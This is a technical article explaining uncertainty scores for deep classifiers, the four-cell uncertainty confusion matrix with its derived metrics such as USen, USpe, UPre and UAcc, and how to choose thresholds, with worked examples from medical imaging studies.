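# Threshold-based uncertainty metrics for evaluating deep classifiers in medical and safety-critical settings

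## Why a classifier's predictions are split into certain and uncertain

A deep classifier is a many-layered neural network that assigns an input, such as a scan, a photograph or a sensor reading, to one of a fixed set of classes. It also outputs probabilities, which an evaluator can use to compute an uncertainty score for each prediction. The score is higher when the model is less sure. Predictions that score above a threshold count as uncertain, and the rest count as certain. The evaluator then checks how often the certain predictions are right and how often the uncertain ones are wrong.

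Predictions are split into certain and uncertain because a classifier can assign high confidence to a wrong prediction. Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger (2023), in *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification*, trained a network to classify lung nodules on CT scans as benign or malignant, then examined its most confident errors. Some were malignant nodules with the outline and brightness typical of the benign ones in the dataset, to which the network assigned a high probability of being benign. Bungert et al. call this a silent failure because nothing in the output gives anyone a reason to look again.

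Overall accuracy does not reveal such a case, since it is an average over a whole test set. Suppose two classifiers are each right on 950 of 1,000 scans, so both have a base accuracy (accuracy on all cases, before setting any aside) of 95%. Classifier A assigns probabilities near 0.6 to its 50 errors and high ones to nearly everything else, while classifier B assigns 0.99 to its errors and its correct predictions alike. A radiologist could find most of A's errors by rereading the few scans with low probabilities, but would have to reread every scan to find B's. This difference matters clinically because, as Gheiji, Elyassirad and colleagues (2026) describe in *UQMIA*, an uncertain prediction can prompt a second read, more imaging or a confirmatory test, whereas a confident error may prompt none of these and affect later decisions.

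### From softmax outputs to an uncertainty score

The last layer of a classifier produces one raw number per class, the logit *z*. The softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to one:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The predicted class is the one with the highest pₖ, and researchers usually call that value the model's confidence. With two classes, confidence depends only on the gap between the logits. A gap of 0.4 gives a confidence of 0.60, a gap of 2.9 gives 0.95, and a gap of 5 gives 0.993.

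The steepness of softmax is one reason to distrust its top probability. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) reports that a classifier of handwritten digits gave random noise an average top probability of 91%. Softmax outputs sum to one whatever the input, so they can't show that an input belongs to none of the classes. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) adds that a network extrapolates its fitted function far beyond the training data, where no data support it, and softmax can turn the result into a probability close to 1.

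Still, the softmax output is where most uncertainty scores begin. The simplest is one minus the highest probability, which gives 0.05 for an output of 0.95 and 0.40 for an output of 0.6. Predictive entropy uses all the probabilities:

H(p) = −Σₖ pₖ log₂ pₖ

For two classes with outputs 0.95 and 0.05, the entropy in base 2 is 0.95 × 0.074 + 0.05 × 4.322 = 0.29. For 0.6 and 0.4 it is 0.6 × 0.737 + 0.4 × 1.322 = 0.97, close to the two-class maximum of 1. Many programs use the natural logarithm instead, which gives 0.20 and 0.67 for these examples and a maximum of 0.69. The difference matters when a threshold chosen for one base is used with the other. A threshold of 0.5 marks a two-class prediction as uncertain when its larger output is below about 0.89 in base 2, but below about 0.80 with the natural logarithm.

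With two classes, entropy and one minus the highest probability always rank predictions in the same order. Bungert and colleagues got identical results for the two measures, to the last printed digit, on their two binary tasks, skin lesions and lung nodules. The results differed slightly only on chest X-rays and cell microscopy, which have more classes. With more than two classes, predictions with the same highest probability can have different entropies. For example, the outputs (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) have entropies of 1 and 1.5 bits.

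### Several predictions for one input

A softmax output comes from one set of weights, and another set might have fitted the training data equally well but given a different answer for the same patient. Two methods estimate how much the answer depends on the weights. *Uncertainty Estimation in Medical Image Classification* (Kurz, Hauser et al., 2022), a systematic review of 22 studies, found that these two were used most often.

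Monte Carlo dropout builds on dropout, a training technique that switches off a random selection of the network's units at each step. Developers normally turn dropout off after training. Gal and Ghahramani leave it on, run the same input through the network many times, and average the outputs. Each pass switches off a different random selection of units, so the predictions vary slightly. Gal and Ghahramani showed mathematically that this approximates Bayesian inference, in which the weights have a probability distribution instead of fixed values. A network already trained with dropout needs no retraining.

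A deep ensemble, the method in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016), consists of several networks trained separately from different random starting weights. The networks reach different solutions, so their predictions for the same input differ. An ensemble of five needs roughly five times as much training, and five times as much computation per scan, as a single network. Dropout avoids the extra training but still needs the extra passes, which a computer can run in parallel.

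The spread of these predictions helps distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge. More training data can reduce it, and it should be high for an image unlike those in the training set, such as one from another hospital's scanner. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data themselves, and more data of the same kind will not remove it. *Predicting Response to Neoadjuvant Chemotherapy in Ovarian Cancer from CT Baseline* (2026) reports something close to aleatoric uncertainty. Many of the model's correct but low-confidence predictions were for patients near the cut-off that the reference standard, RECIST 1.1, uses to separate responders from non-responders, so the label itself was borderline. Closeness to the cut-off did not explain the model's confident errors, which the study treats as failures that need case-by-case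 review.

Mutual information isolates the epistemic part. It is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average of the separate entropies:

MI = H(average of the T predictions) − average of the T entropies

If both networks in an ensemble of two output 0.6 for "malignant", the average is 0.6 and its entropy, the predictive entropy, is 0.97. Each network's separate entropy is also 0.97, so the mutual information is zero, which means both networks give the same ambiguous prediction. If one network outputs 0.95 and the other 0.25, the separate entropies are 0.29 and 0.81, with a mean of 0.55. The average output is still 0.6, so the mutual information is now 0.42, but the predictive entropy is still 0.97 and cannot distinguish this case from the first.

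Researchers don't agree on whether the spread of a classifier's predictions measures aleatoric or epistemic uncertainty. Huang, Ruan and colleagues (2023), in *A review of uncertainty quantification in medical image analysis*, class the variance of the predictions as aleatoric. Hauke, Wienholt and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian uncertainty estimation improves clinical decision making in medical AI agents*, treat its square root, the standard deviation over 30 dropout passes, as epistemic. Their data partly support this. They trained ten chest X-ray classifiers on between about 138 and 137,593 images, and more data lowered the standard deviation at every stage of training, as expected if it reflects missing knowledge. But it also rose again late in training as the network began to overfit, so it doesn't depend only on the amount of data. The formula used in an evaluation is therefore a better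 guide to what was measured than the word "epistemic".

### Calibration and error ranking

People who speak of "good" uncertainty estimates may mean either of two properties, and a model can have one without the other.

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, explain it with 100 predictions at a confidence of 0.8: if the model is well calibrated, about 80 of them are right. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). The evaluator sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of correct predictions, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

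ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of predictions in bin *m* and N is the total. The same calculation works for the predicted probability of a single class. In the ovarian cancer study's five bins, the mean predicted probabilities of the positive class were 0.13, 0.31, 0.49, 0.74 and 0.87, and the observed shares of positives were 0.33, 0.50, 0.75, 0.75 and 1.00. The bins held 9, 18, 12, 8 and 7 patients, so the weighted gap is 0.17. This figure is fragile because the bins are so small. If one patient in the last bin had a different outcome, the observed share there would change by about 14 percentage points.

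Guo and colleagues found that the deep networks of 2017 were overconfident, unlike the smaller ones of a decade before. They suggested that once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can reduce its training loss further only by raising its predicted probabilities. The finding no longer holds for neural networks in general, though many papers still repeat it as if it did. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that newer image models were underconfident on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. ConvNeXt, a recent convolutional network, was right 86.2% of the time with an ECE of 0.094, compared with 81.8% and 0.038 for an older vision transformer. The pattern did not hold on four biomedical datasets, where convolutional networks, including ConvNeXt, were better calibrated than transformers. Evaluators therefore can't infer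 the direction or size of miscalibration from a model's age and have to measure it on the data at hand.

The other property is error ranking, which means that wrong predictions get higher uncertainty scores than right ones. *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction* (2023) lists "failure prediction", "misclassification detection" and "ordinal ranking" as names for the same task. A common measure is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly drawn wrong prediction has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly drawn right one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking.

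Ten scans are enough to pull the two apart. Two classifiers both get eight right and two wrong, with these confidences:

| | Eight correct predictions | Two wrong predictions | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier C | 0.80 each | 0.80 each | 0 | 0.5 |
| Classifier D | 0.99 each | 0.97 each | 0.19 | 1.0 |

Classifier C is perfectly calibrated, but it gives every prediction the same confidence, so its confidence can't be used to find errors. Classifier D is badly overconfident, yet a threshold of 0.02 on one minus the highest probability separates both of its errors from all of its correct predictions.

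Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022), in *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, used a simulation to show that calibration can worsen without affecting how well confidence separates right from wrong predictions. They gave two simulated models identical predictions on 10,000 cases, then compressed one model's confidences into the range from 0.9 to 1 without changing their order. The ECE rose from 0.02 to 0.45, while the AUROC stayed at 0.82. A real classifier can also be highly confident in its wrong answers and still separate them from its right ones. Hendrycks and Gimpel's digit classifier gave its wrong answers an average probability of 86%, but its AUROC was 0.97 because its right answers tended to score even higher. Good calibration doesn't guarantee good separation, either. In *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark of methods that detect false statements by language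 models, one method with well-calibrated scores had an AUROC of 0.527, barely above chance, while another with an ECE of 0.372 reached 0.638.

Even a well-calibrated model can fail silently. If a perfectly calibrated model makes 1,000 predictions at a confidence of 0.95, about 50 of them will be wrong, and these will have the same confidence as the correct ones.

Researchers disagree about whether recalibrating a classifier helps to find its errors. The most common method, temperature scaling, divides all logits by a single number fitted on held-out data. This doesn't change the predicted classes, and Bernhardt and colleagues argue that it doesn't change how inputs rank by confidence either. Their argument holds exactly for two classes, but with three or more, the rescaling can swap the order of two inputs. *Two Sides of Miscalibration* (2023) cites a claim by Zhu and colleagues that most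 calibration techniques make it harder to separate right from wrong predictions, but argues that suitable techniques can make it easier in certain tasks. Either way, a lower ECE is not evidence of better error detection.

### What the threshold adds

An uncertainty score is continuous, but a clinic or a vehicle has to do something definite with each case, so a threshold turns the score into a yes-or-no decision. The system acts on its own prediction if the score is at or below the threshold. Otherwise it passes the case to a person or a fallback system, which is called referral. Guo and colleagues mention a doctor who takes over when a diagnosis network has low confidence, and a self-driving car that relies more on its other sensors for braking when its pedestrian detector has low confidence. Each prediction is also either right or wrong, so there are four possible outcomes, and the most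 dangerous is a wrong prediction classified as certain.

How well a threshold can separate errors from correct predictions depends only on the order of the confidence scores, but calibration determines where the threshold must be set. In Bernhardt's simulation, a confidence cut-off of 0.5 on the calibrated model refers exactly the same cases as a cut-off of 0.95 on the overconfident model. Using 0.5 on the overconfident model would refer no cases.

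A yes-or-no flag may help a user more than the uncertainty score behind it, even though the flag carries less information. Hauke and colleagues passed chest X-ray results to an AI agent, a language-model program that had to commit to each finding or escalate it, for example to a radiologist. The agent escalated 63% of the classifier's errors when given the raw probabilities and standard deviations, and 79% when given a yes-or-no flag computed from the same information. On findings with above-median uncertainty, confident misdiagnoses fell from 8.5% to 2.7% with the flag. Part of that drop came from the agent escalating more of those findings overall, 84% instead of 66%, which means much more work for whoever does the second reading. The test covered 500 cases from a single institution and involved no clinicians, so it is unclear whether a radiologist would also do better with the flag than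 with the numbers.

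## Counting the four outcomes and computing the metrics

To count the four outcomes, an evaluator needs a test set with known labels, the classifier's predicted class and uncertainty score for each case, and an uncertainty threshold. The evaluator marks each prediction as correct or incorrect by comparing it with the label, and as certain or uncertain by comparing its score with the threshold. Each prediction then has one of the four outcomes.

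Take an invented set of 1,000 scans. The classifier is right on 950, and the threshold flags 40 of the 50 errors along with 160 correct predictions:

| | Certain | Uncertain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | True certainty (TC): 790 | False uncertainty (FU): 160 | 950 |
| Wrong | False certainty (FC): 10 | True uncertainty (TU): 40 | 50 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

"True" and "false" describe whether the prediction was flagged correctly, not whether the diagnosis was correct. A true uncertainty is a wrong prediction that was flagged as uncertain. The 10 false certainties are wrong predictions that passed without a flag. The 160 false uncertainties are correct predictions that were flagged, so someone has to reread those cases.

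All the usual metrics are ratios of these counts:

| Metric | Meaning | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty sensitivity (USen) | Share of wrong predictions called uncertain | TU / (TU + FC) | 40 / 50 = 0.80 |
| Uncertainty specificity (USpe) | Share of correct predictions called certain | TC / (TC + FU) | 790 / 950 = 0.83 |
| Uncertainty precision (UPre) | Share of uncertain predictions that are wrong | TU / (TU + FU) | 40 / 200 = 0.20 |
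| Uncertainty accuracy (UAcc) | Share of all predictions that are correct and certain or wrong and uncertain | (TC + TU) / N | 830 / 1,000 = 0.83 |
| Coverage | Share of cases called certain | (TC + FC) / N | 800 / 1,000 = 0.80 |
| Retained accuracy | Accuracy on the cases called certain | TC / (TC + FC) | 790 / 800 = 0.9875 |

USen looks only at wrong predictions and USpe only at correct ones, so neither depends directly on how many errors the classifier makes. UPre does. If the classifier got 200 scans wrong instead of 50, and the threshold still flagged the same shares of wrong and correct predictions, UPre would rise from 0.20 to 0.54 with no improvement in the uncertainty score. UAcc also depends on the error rate, because it is a weighted average:

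UAcc = base accuracy × USpe + (1 − base accuracy) × USen

In the example the weights are 0.95 and 0.05, so USpe counts 19 times as much as USen.

Some of these ratios can have a zero denominator. USen is undefined if the classifier makes no errors, UPre if the threshold flags nothing, and retained accuracy if it flags everything. This happens easily with small test sets, and software that silently prints 0 or 1 gives a misleading result. Publishing the four counts avoids the problem and lets readers compute any ratio that was not reported.

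### Where the metrics came from

Mukhoti and Gal (2018), in *Evaluating Bayesian Deep Learning Methods for Semantic Segmentation*, needed a way to compare networks that assign a class to every pixel of a street scene. Nobody has a "true" uncertainty to compare the scores with, so they used accuracy instead. Their premise was that a confident prediction should be accurate, while an unconfident one may or may not be. They turned this into two conditional probabilities, where *n* is a count and the subscripts stand for accurate or inaccurate and certain or uncertain:

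p(accurate | certain) = n_ac / (n_ac + n_ic)

p(uncertain | inaccurate) = n_iu / (n_ic + n_iu)

These are retained accuracy and USen under other names. Neither formula includes the correct but uncertain cases, which fits the premise. Mukhoti and Gal's combined measure, patch accuracy versus patch uncertainty (PAvPU), does include them:

PAvPU = (n_ac + n_iu) / (n_ac + n_au + n_ic + n_iu)

PAvPU therefore penalises a correct but uncertain prediction, although the premise allows for one.

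PAvPU counts patches rather than pixels, using a square window that moves across the image. A patch is accurate if the share of its pixels classified correctly exceeds an accuracy threshold, and uncertain if the average uncertainty of its pixels exceeds an uncertainty threshold. Mukhoti and Gal chose patches because uncertainty tends to cover regions of neighbouring pixels, and whole regions are more useful to later processing steps. They used patches of 4 × 4 pixels and an accuracy threshold of 0.5, so a patch counts as accurate if nine of its 16 pixels are correct. PAvPU depends on the patch size and both thresholds, so a reported value means little without all three.

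Mukhoti and Gal's results on Cityscapes, a collection of street images, show that the measures can disagree. For the same network with Monte Carlo dropout, using mutual information as the uncertainty score instead of predictive entropy raised PAvPU from 0.786 to 0.827 but lowered the share of wrong patches flagged as uncertain from 0.896 to 0.672. The paper does not report the counts, but the three published ratios imply that about 9% of patches were wrong. Out of every 1,000 patches, mutual information flagged about 60 fewer correct ones and missed about 20 more wrong ones, a net gain of about 40 in PAvPU. Part of the difference may come from the thresholds, since they set each one at the average of its own score on validation data.

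Krishnan and Tickoo (2020), in *Improving model calibration with accuracy versus uncertainty optimization*, dropped the patches and counted whole predictions. Their accuracy versus uncertainty measure (AvU) is

AvU = (n_AC + n_IU) / (n_AC + n_AU + n_IC + n_IU)

They wanted it mainly as the basis for a training loss. In the same year, *Objective Evaluation of Deep Uncertainty Predictions for COVID-19 Detection* (Asgharnezhad, Shamsi and colleagues, 2020) arranged the four counts as an "uncertainty confusion matrix", modelled on the confusion matrix for ordinary classifiers. The names TC, FU, FC and TU come from this paper, as do USen, USpe, UPre and UAcc.

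UAcc and AvU are the same ratio, as both divide the number of correct-and-certain plus wrong-and-uncertain predictions by the total. PAvPU becomes that ratio too when each patch is a single pixel. The pixel's accuracy is either 1 or 0, so the accuracy threshold no longer matters, and the patch's average uncertainty is the pixel's own. A classified scan can be treated the same way, as one pixel with one label. Asgharnezhad and colleagues credit Mukhoti and Gal as part of their motivation and describe their own metrics as introduced for the first time, but for UAcc and USen, only the names were new.

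### The same ratio in the literature on rejection

The ratio is older still. Researchers had long studied classifiers with a reject option, which can withhold a prediction. Rejecting a case corresponds to calling it uncertain. Condessa, Bioucas-Dias and Kovačević (2015), in *Performance measures for classification systems with rejection*, proposed three measures for evaluating such classifiers.

Nonrejected accuracy is retained accuracy. It has a weakness that they point out themselves: a rule that rejects every error gets a perfect score however many correct predictions it rejects as well. Classification quality, Q, is the share of cases that are either correct and kept or wrong and rejected, which is UAcc. It reaches 1 only if the rule rejects every error and nothing else. Rejection quality, φ, compares the ratio of wrong to correct predictions among the rejected cases with the same ratio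 in the whole test set:

φ = (TU / FU) ÷ ((TU + FC) / (TC + FU))

For the 1,000 scans, this is (40 / 160) ÷ (50 / 950) = 4.75. A value of 1 means flagging does no better than picking cases at random. The formula simplifies to USen / (1 − USpe), known in medicine as the positive likelihood ratio of a diagnostic test.

Condessa and colleagues also derive a formula that is handy for reading other people's results. If *r* is the share of rejected cases, A(r) the retained accuracy and A(0) the base accuracy, then

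Q(r) = 2 × A(r) × (1 − r) + r − A(0)

In the example, this gives a UAcc of 2 × 0.9875 × 0.80 + 0.20 − 0.95 = 0.83. Many papers report only base accuracy, coverage and retained accuracy, which are enough to compute UAcc. With the total number of cases, the counts in all four cells can be computed too.

*Robust hyperspectral image classification with rejection fields* (2015) interprets Q as the accuracy a classifier without rejection would need to make as many correct decisions as the classifier with rejection. The classifier in the example, with a Q of 0.83, therefore matches one that decides every scan and gets 830 right. In this comparison, an error sent to a radiologist counts as much as a correct diagnosis.

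Retained accuracy and classification quality can move in opposite directions. Mena, Pujol and Vitrià (2020), in *Dirichlet Uncertainty Wrappers for Actionable Algorithm Accuracy Accountability and Auditability*, took a sentiment classifier trained on reviews of electronics and applied it to reviews of music, where its base accuracy was 90.4%. They then rejected the most uncertain predictions:

| Share rejected | Nonrejected accuracy | Classification quality | Rejection quality |
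|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95.0% | 90.7% | 10.7 |
| 20% | 96.5% | 83.9% | 4.8 |
| 30% | 97.3% | 75.8% | 3.3 |

Fewer than 10% of the predictions were wrong, so at a rejection rate of 30% at least two thirds of the rejected reviews had been classified correctly. The remaining predictions were more accurate, but raising the rejection rate also discarded more correct ones.

Whether that cost is worth paying depends on the application. Condessa and colleagues assign a cost of 1 to a wrong prediction that the system keeps and a cost of ρ, between 0 and 1, to each rejection. For a given classifier, they identify three cases in which one rejection rule beats another whatever the value of ρ:

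- Both reject the same number of cases, and one keeps more correct predictions.
- Both keep the same number of correct predictions, and one rejects more cases, which means it catches more errors.
- Both keep the same number of errors, and one rejects fewer cases.

Outside these cases, the better threshold depends on ρ. Suppose a higher threshold on the 1,000 scans flags 100 of them, 30 of which are errors, and leaves 20 errors unflagged. If each unflagged error counts as 1 unit of harm and each referral as ρ, the total harm is 20 + 100ρ, compared with 10 + 200ρ for the original threshold. The original does less harm if ρ is below 0.1, meaning that an unflagged error is more than ten times as bad as a referral. UAcc is 0.91 for the higher threshold and 0.83 for the original, whatever the value of ρ.

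This is because UAcc implicitly fixes ρ at 0.5. The number of predictions that count against UAcc is FU + FC, which equals 2 × FC plus the number of referrals minus the number of errors. The number of errors is constant for a given classifier, so the threshold with the highest UAcc also has the lowest cost at ρ = 0.5. A hospital that considers a missed tumour worse than two unnecessary second readings should not choose between thresholds by UAcc alone.

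### Which cell is "positive"

Some papers use true and false positives and negatives instead of the four names, but they do not all define "positive" the same way. Asgharnezhad and colleagues treat a flagged error as the positive finding, so TU corresponds to a true positive and TC to a true negative. *Uncertainty-Aware Credit Card Fraud Detection Using Deep Learning* (Habibpour, Gharoun and colleagues, 2021) uses the same mapping, but a few lines earlier it explains an ordinary true positive as a case predicted "correct" that is in fact correct. Applying that explanation to the uncertainty matrix would reverse the mapping.

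The review by Huang and colleagues mixes two conventions. Its text treats a prediction as positive when it is certain, but its list defines a true positive as a prediction that is uncertain and wrong. The list then labels certain but wrong predictions FP and uncertain but correct ones FN, the reverse of what that definition requires. For the 1,000 scans, applying the textbook formulas to these labels gives a "sensitivity" of 40 / (40 + 160) = 0.20, which is UPre, a "precision" of 40 / (40 + 10) = 0.80, which is USen, and a "specificity" of 0.9875, which is retained accuracy. Only UAcc is unaffected, because it does not distinguish FP from FN.

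The names of the cells convert as follows:

| Source or convention | Correct, certain | Correct, uncertain | Wrong, certain | Wrong, uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asgharnezhad and colleagues | TC | FU | FC | TU |
| Mukhoti and Gal | n_ac | n_au | n_ic | n_iu |
| Krishnan and Tickoo | AC | AU | IC | IU |
| Condessa and colleagues | Accurate, nonrejected | Accurate, rejected | Misclassified, nonrejected | Misclassified, rejected |
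| Uncertain is positive | TN | FP | FN | TP |
| Certain is positive | TP | FN | FP | TN |
| Huang and colleagues | TN | FN | FP | TP |

The metrics change names accordingly:

| Metric | If uncertain is positive | If certain is positive | Other names |
|---|---|---|---|
| USen | Sensitivity, recall | Specificity | Uncertainty recall, p(uncertain given inaccurate) |
| USpe | Specificity | Sensitivity, recall | Correct certain ratio |
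| UPre | Precision | Negative predictive value | |
| Retained accuracy | Negative predictive value | Precision | Nonrejected accuracy, p(accurate given certain) |
| UAcc | Accuracy | Accuracy | AvU, one-pixel PAvPU, classification quality |

If a paper's convention is unclear, the quickest check is to find the cell that counts confident errors and see which ratios include it. That cell appears in USen and retained accuracy but not in USpe or UPre.

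### The COVID-19 chest X-ray study

Asgharnezhad and colleagues introduced their matrix in a study of 522 chest X-rays collected in Iran, 391 from patients with COVID-19 and 131 from people without it. They called the second group "normal", though some may have had other diseases. They used 75% of the images for training and 25% for testing. They pretrained a DenseNet121, a convolutional network, on thousands of chest X-rays from other datasets and used it to turn each image in the study into a list of features, which smaller networks then classified. Over 100 repetitions, accuracy averaged 93.9%, with a standard deviation of 1.7 percentage points.

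The study compared three sources of uncertainty estimates: Monte Carlo dropout, an ensemble of 30 networks with varying layer sizes, and an ensemble whose members also ran with dropout. It used predictive entropy as the uncertainty score for all three. For example, given two X-rays of people without COVID-19, the dropout network classified one correctly with an entropy of 0.17 and the other wrongly with an entropy of 0.45. At a threshold of 0.3, the first is a true certainty and the second a true uncertainty.

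Asgharnezhad and colleagues computed the metrics for thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9 and reported detailed results for 0.3, which they considered a good trade-off. They don't describe a separate validation set for choosing this threshold. They also don't give the base of the logarithm in the entropy formula, so a threshold of 0.3 could flag predictions with a top probability below about 0.95 if the base is 2, or about 0.91 if the logarithm is natural.

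The first four columns of figures below are the published results. The last two do not appear in the study and are a reconstruction from its rates:

| Method | UAcc | USen | USpe | UPre | Errors flagged | Correct predictions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 71.2% | 0.833 | 0.704 | 0.119 | 5 of 6 | 37 of 125 |
| Ensemble with dropout | 76.3% | 0.777 | 0.762 | 0.194 | 7 of 9 | 29 of 122 |
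| Ensemble | 77.8% | 0.833 | 0.776 | 0.151 | 5 of 6 | 28 of 125 |

The test set probably contained 131 images, since a quarter of 522 is 130.5. For the ensemble, a USen of 0.833 suggests that it flagged 5 of 6 errors, which leaves 125 correct predictions. A USpe of 0.776 means that 97 of those were certain and 28 were not. These reconstructed counts give a UPre of 5 / 33 = 0.1515 and a UAcc of 102 / 131 = 77.86%, which match the published figures if the study truncated them instead of rounding. The counts for the ensemble with dropout fit equally well.

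The counts for the dropout row give a UAcc of 93 / 131 = 71.0%, not the published 71.2%. A different test set would not explain the mismatch, because the published UPre implies an error rate of about 4.6% and the published UAcc implies one of about 6%. At least one figure in that row is probably a misprint. Asgharnezhad, Shamsi and colleagues (2022) repeat the table unchanged in the journal version of *Objective evaluation of deep uncertainty predictions for COVID-19 detection*, and add that they repeated each experiment 100 times. Averages over 100 runs would be unlikely to match simple fractions such as 5/6 and 7/9, so the table most likely describes a single run.

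If so, the differences between the methods come from very few images. The two ensembles are 1.5 percentage points apart in UAcc, a difference of two X-rays. The plain ensemble and Monte Carlo dropout made the same number of errors and flagged the same number of them, so the ensemble scored higher only because it flagged nine fewer correct predictions. USen is even less certain, since flagging one more error would have raised the ensemble's value to 1.0 and flagging one fewer would have lowered it to 0.67. An exact 95% confidence interval for 5 out of 6 is 0.36 to 0.996.

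The study concludes that ensembles capture uncertainty more reliably, and states that the pattern in UAcc also holds for the other metrics. Its table contradicts the second claim, because the ensemble with dropout has the highest UPre and the lowest USen. That USen is low because of small numbers, as the method caught seven of its nine errors, which is still more errors than either of the other methods caught. The 77.8% is not necessarily a good result either, since a threshold that flagged nothing would have given the ensemble a UAcc of 95.4%.

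Asgharnezhad and colleagues attribute the low UPre values to the classifiers' high accuracy, which leaves few errors to flag. This is supported by the fraud study by Habibpour and colleagues, who used the same three methods on 12,398 test transactions with a threshold of 0.4. Their classifier was wrong about 10% of the time, and UPre was 0.32 to 0.33, about twice as high as for the X-rays, even though USen was only 0.63 to 0.69. If the X-ray ensemble had kept its USen and USpe but had a 10% error rate, its UPre would have been 0.29 instead of 0.15. Most of the gap between the two studies therefore comes from their error rates rather than the quality of their uncertainty scores.

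## Choosing the uncertainty score and the threshold

An uncertainty threshold of 0.3 can be interpreted only if the evaluator also states the score, the base of the logarithm, the number of classes and any rescaling. For example, the maximum predictive entropy for K classes is log K. In base 2, this is 1 for two classes and 3 for eight. With the natural logarithm, it is 0.69 for two classes and 2.08 for eight. Some programs divide the entropy by this maximum so that every score lies between 0 and 1. The table shows how low the highest class probability has to fall before a threshold of 0.3 flags the prediction. It has two columns for eight classes because the entropy also depends on how the remaining probability is distributed among the other classes.

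| Entropy | Two classes | Eight classes, remainder on one class | Eight classes, remainder spread over seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base 2 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Natural logarithm | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Divided by its maximum | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.87 |

For example, an output of 0.80 for one class and 0.20 for another has an entropy of 0.72 in base 2, so a two-class model would flag it as uncertain. In an eight-class model, dividing by the maximum of 3 lowers the score to 0.24, and the same output counts as certain. Other programs rescale with the lowest and highest scores in a dataset, so the same raw entropy can get a different score in another dataset.

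A paper can even leave unclear whether its threshold applies to confidence or to uncertainty. In *Transfer learning with fuzzy decision support for multi-class lung disease classification*, Yadav, Singh and colleagues (2025) define uncertainty as one minus the highest probability, but apply their "uncertainty threshold" of 0.75 to the highest probability. This is equivalent to a threshold of 0.25 on the uncertainty score. A reader who applied 0.75 to the uncertainty score would flag only predictions whose highest probability is below 0.25.

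The base of the logarithm affects where the threshold has to be, but not how well the score ranks errors. The choice between scores matters when they rank cases differently, as predictive entropy and mutual information can. An evaluator can compare their AUROC on validation data before setting a threshold. It also helps to check how many distinct values a score can take. The variation ratio, for example, is the share of predictions that differ from the most common one. With five networks and two classes, it can only be 0, 0.2 or 0.4, so only two thresholds flag some cases but not all.

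### Rules based on the scores alone

The simplest rule is a fixed value, such as the 0.3 in the COVID-19 study. If the evaluator writes it down before seeing any results, nobody can tune it to make the model look better. But a fixed value isn't based on the error rate or the workload, and the share of cases it flags can change whenever developers retrain the model.

Using the median score as the threshold avoids the problem of scale and needs no labels, but it flags half the cases however accurate the classifier is. On the 1,000 scans from the previous section, with 50 errors, it would flag 500 cases, so UPre could not exceed 0.10 even if the score ranked every error above every correct prediction. The rule also limits UAcc.

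Other percentiles work the same way and suit a clinic that can review only a fixed number of cases. *SpatialUQ* (2026) simulated this by referring the 2,349 most uncertain of 25,596 chest X-rays. About 55% of the referred images were failures by the study's criterion, but these were only 20% of all failures, so roughly 5,100 failures were among the images that nobody would review. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) applies a percentile within each image, so the same share of pixels from each image goes to review. It points out that this sends pixels in easy images to review needlessly and may send too few in hard ones.

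Singh and Principe (2022), in *Quantifying Model Uncertainty for Semantic Segmentation using Operators in the RKHS*, place the threshold at a fraction *t* of the range of scores in the training or validation data:

threshold = u_min + t × (u_max − u_min)

The threshold can be set a fraction *t* of the way from the lowest uncertainty score in the validation set to the highest. Varying *t* from 0 to 1 puts methods with different scales on a common axis, but the threshold at each *t* then depends on only those two scores. If validation scores run from 0.01 to 0.61, *t* = 0.5 gives a threshold of 0.31. One additional case with a score of 0.97 raises it to 0.49.

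When two scores rank cases identically, a percentile threshold flags the same cases with either score, but a threshold set at a fraction of each score's range can flag different cases. For a two-class model, half the full range of base-2 entropy is 0.5, which flags predictions whose highest probability is below 0.89. Half the full range of one minus the highest probability is 0.25, which flags only those below 0.75.

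### Rules that need labelled cases

With labels, an evaluator can try every threshold on a validation set and keep the one that maximises a summary measure. Two common choices are Youden's index and the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

J = USen + USpe − 1

MCC = (TU × TC − FU × FC) / √((TU + FU)(TU + FC)(TC + FU)(TC + FC))

Both measures are 0 when flagging is unrelated to errors and 1 when it is perfect, but they can peak at different thresholds. The table compares the original threshold for the 1,000 scans with the higher threshold, which flags 30 errors and 70 correct predictions.

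| | Original threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| USen | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| USpe | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| Youden's index | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| MCC | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| UAcc | 0.83 | 0.91 |

Youden's index is higher at the original threshold because it weights USen and USpe equally. With 19 correct predictions for every error, one missed error lowers the index as much as 19 unnecessary reviews. If the classifier were wrong on 20% of scans, one missed error would lower it only as much as four unnecessary reviews. This ratio depends only on the classifier's error rate, so the hospital cannot choose it.

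*Beyond Blur* (2026) rejects Youden's index for a related reason. It screens skin photographs for remote diagnosis, where rejecting a usable photograph may restrict a patient's access to care, while accepting a poor one mainly wastes a doctor's time. It therefore uses the highest threshold that still accepts at least 90% of usable photographs.

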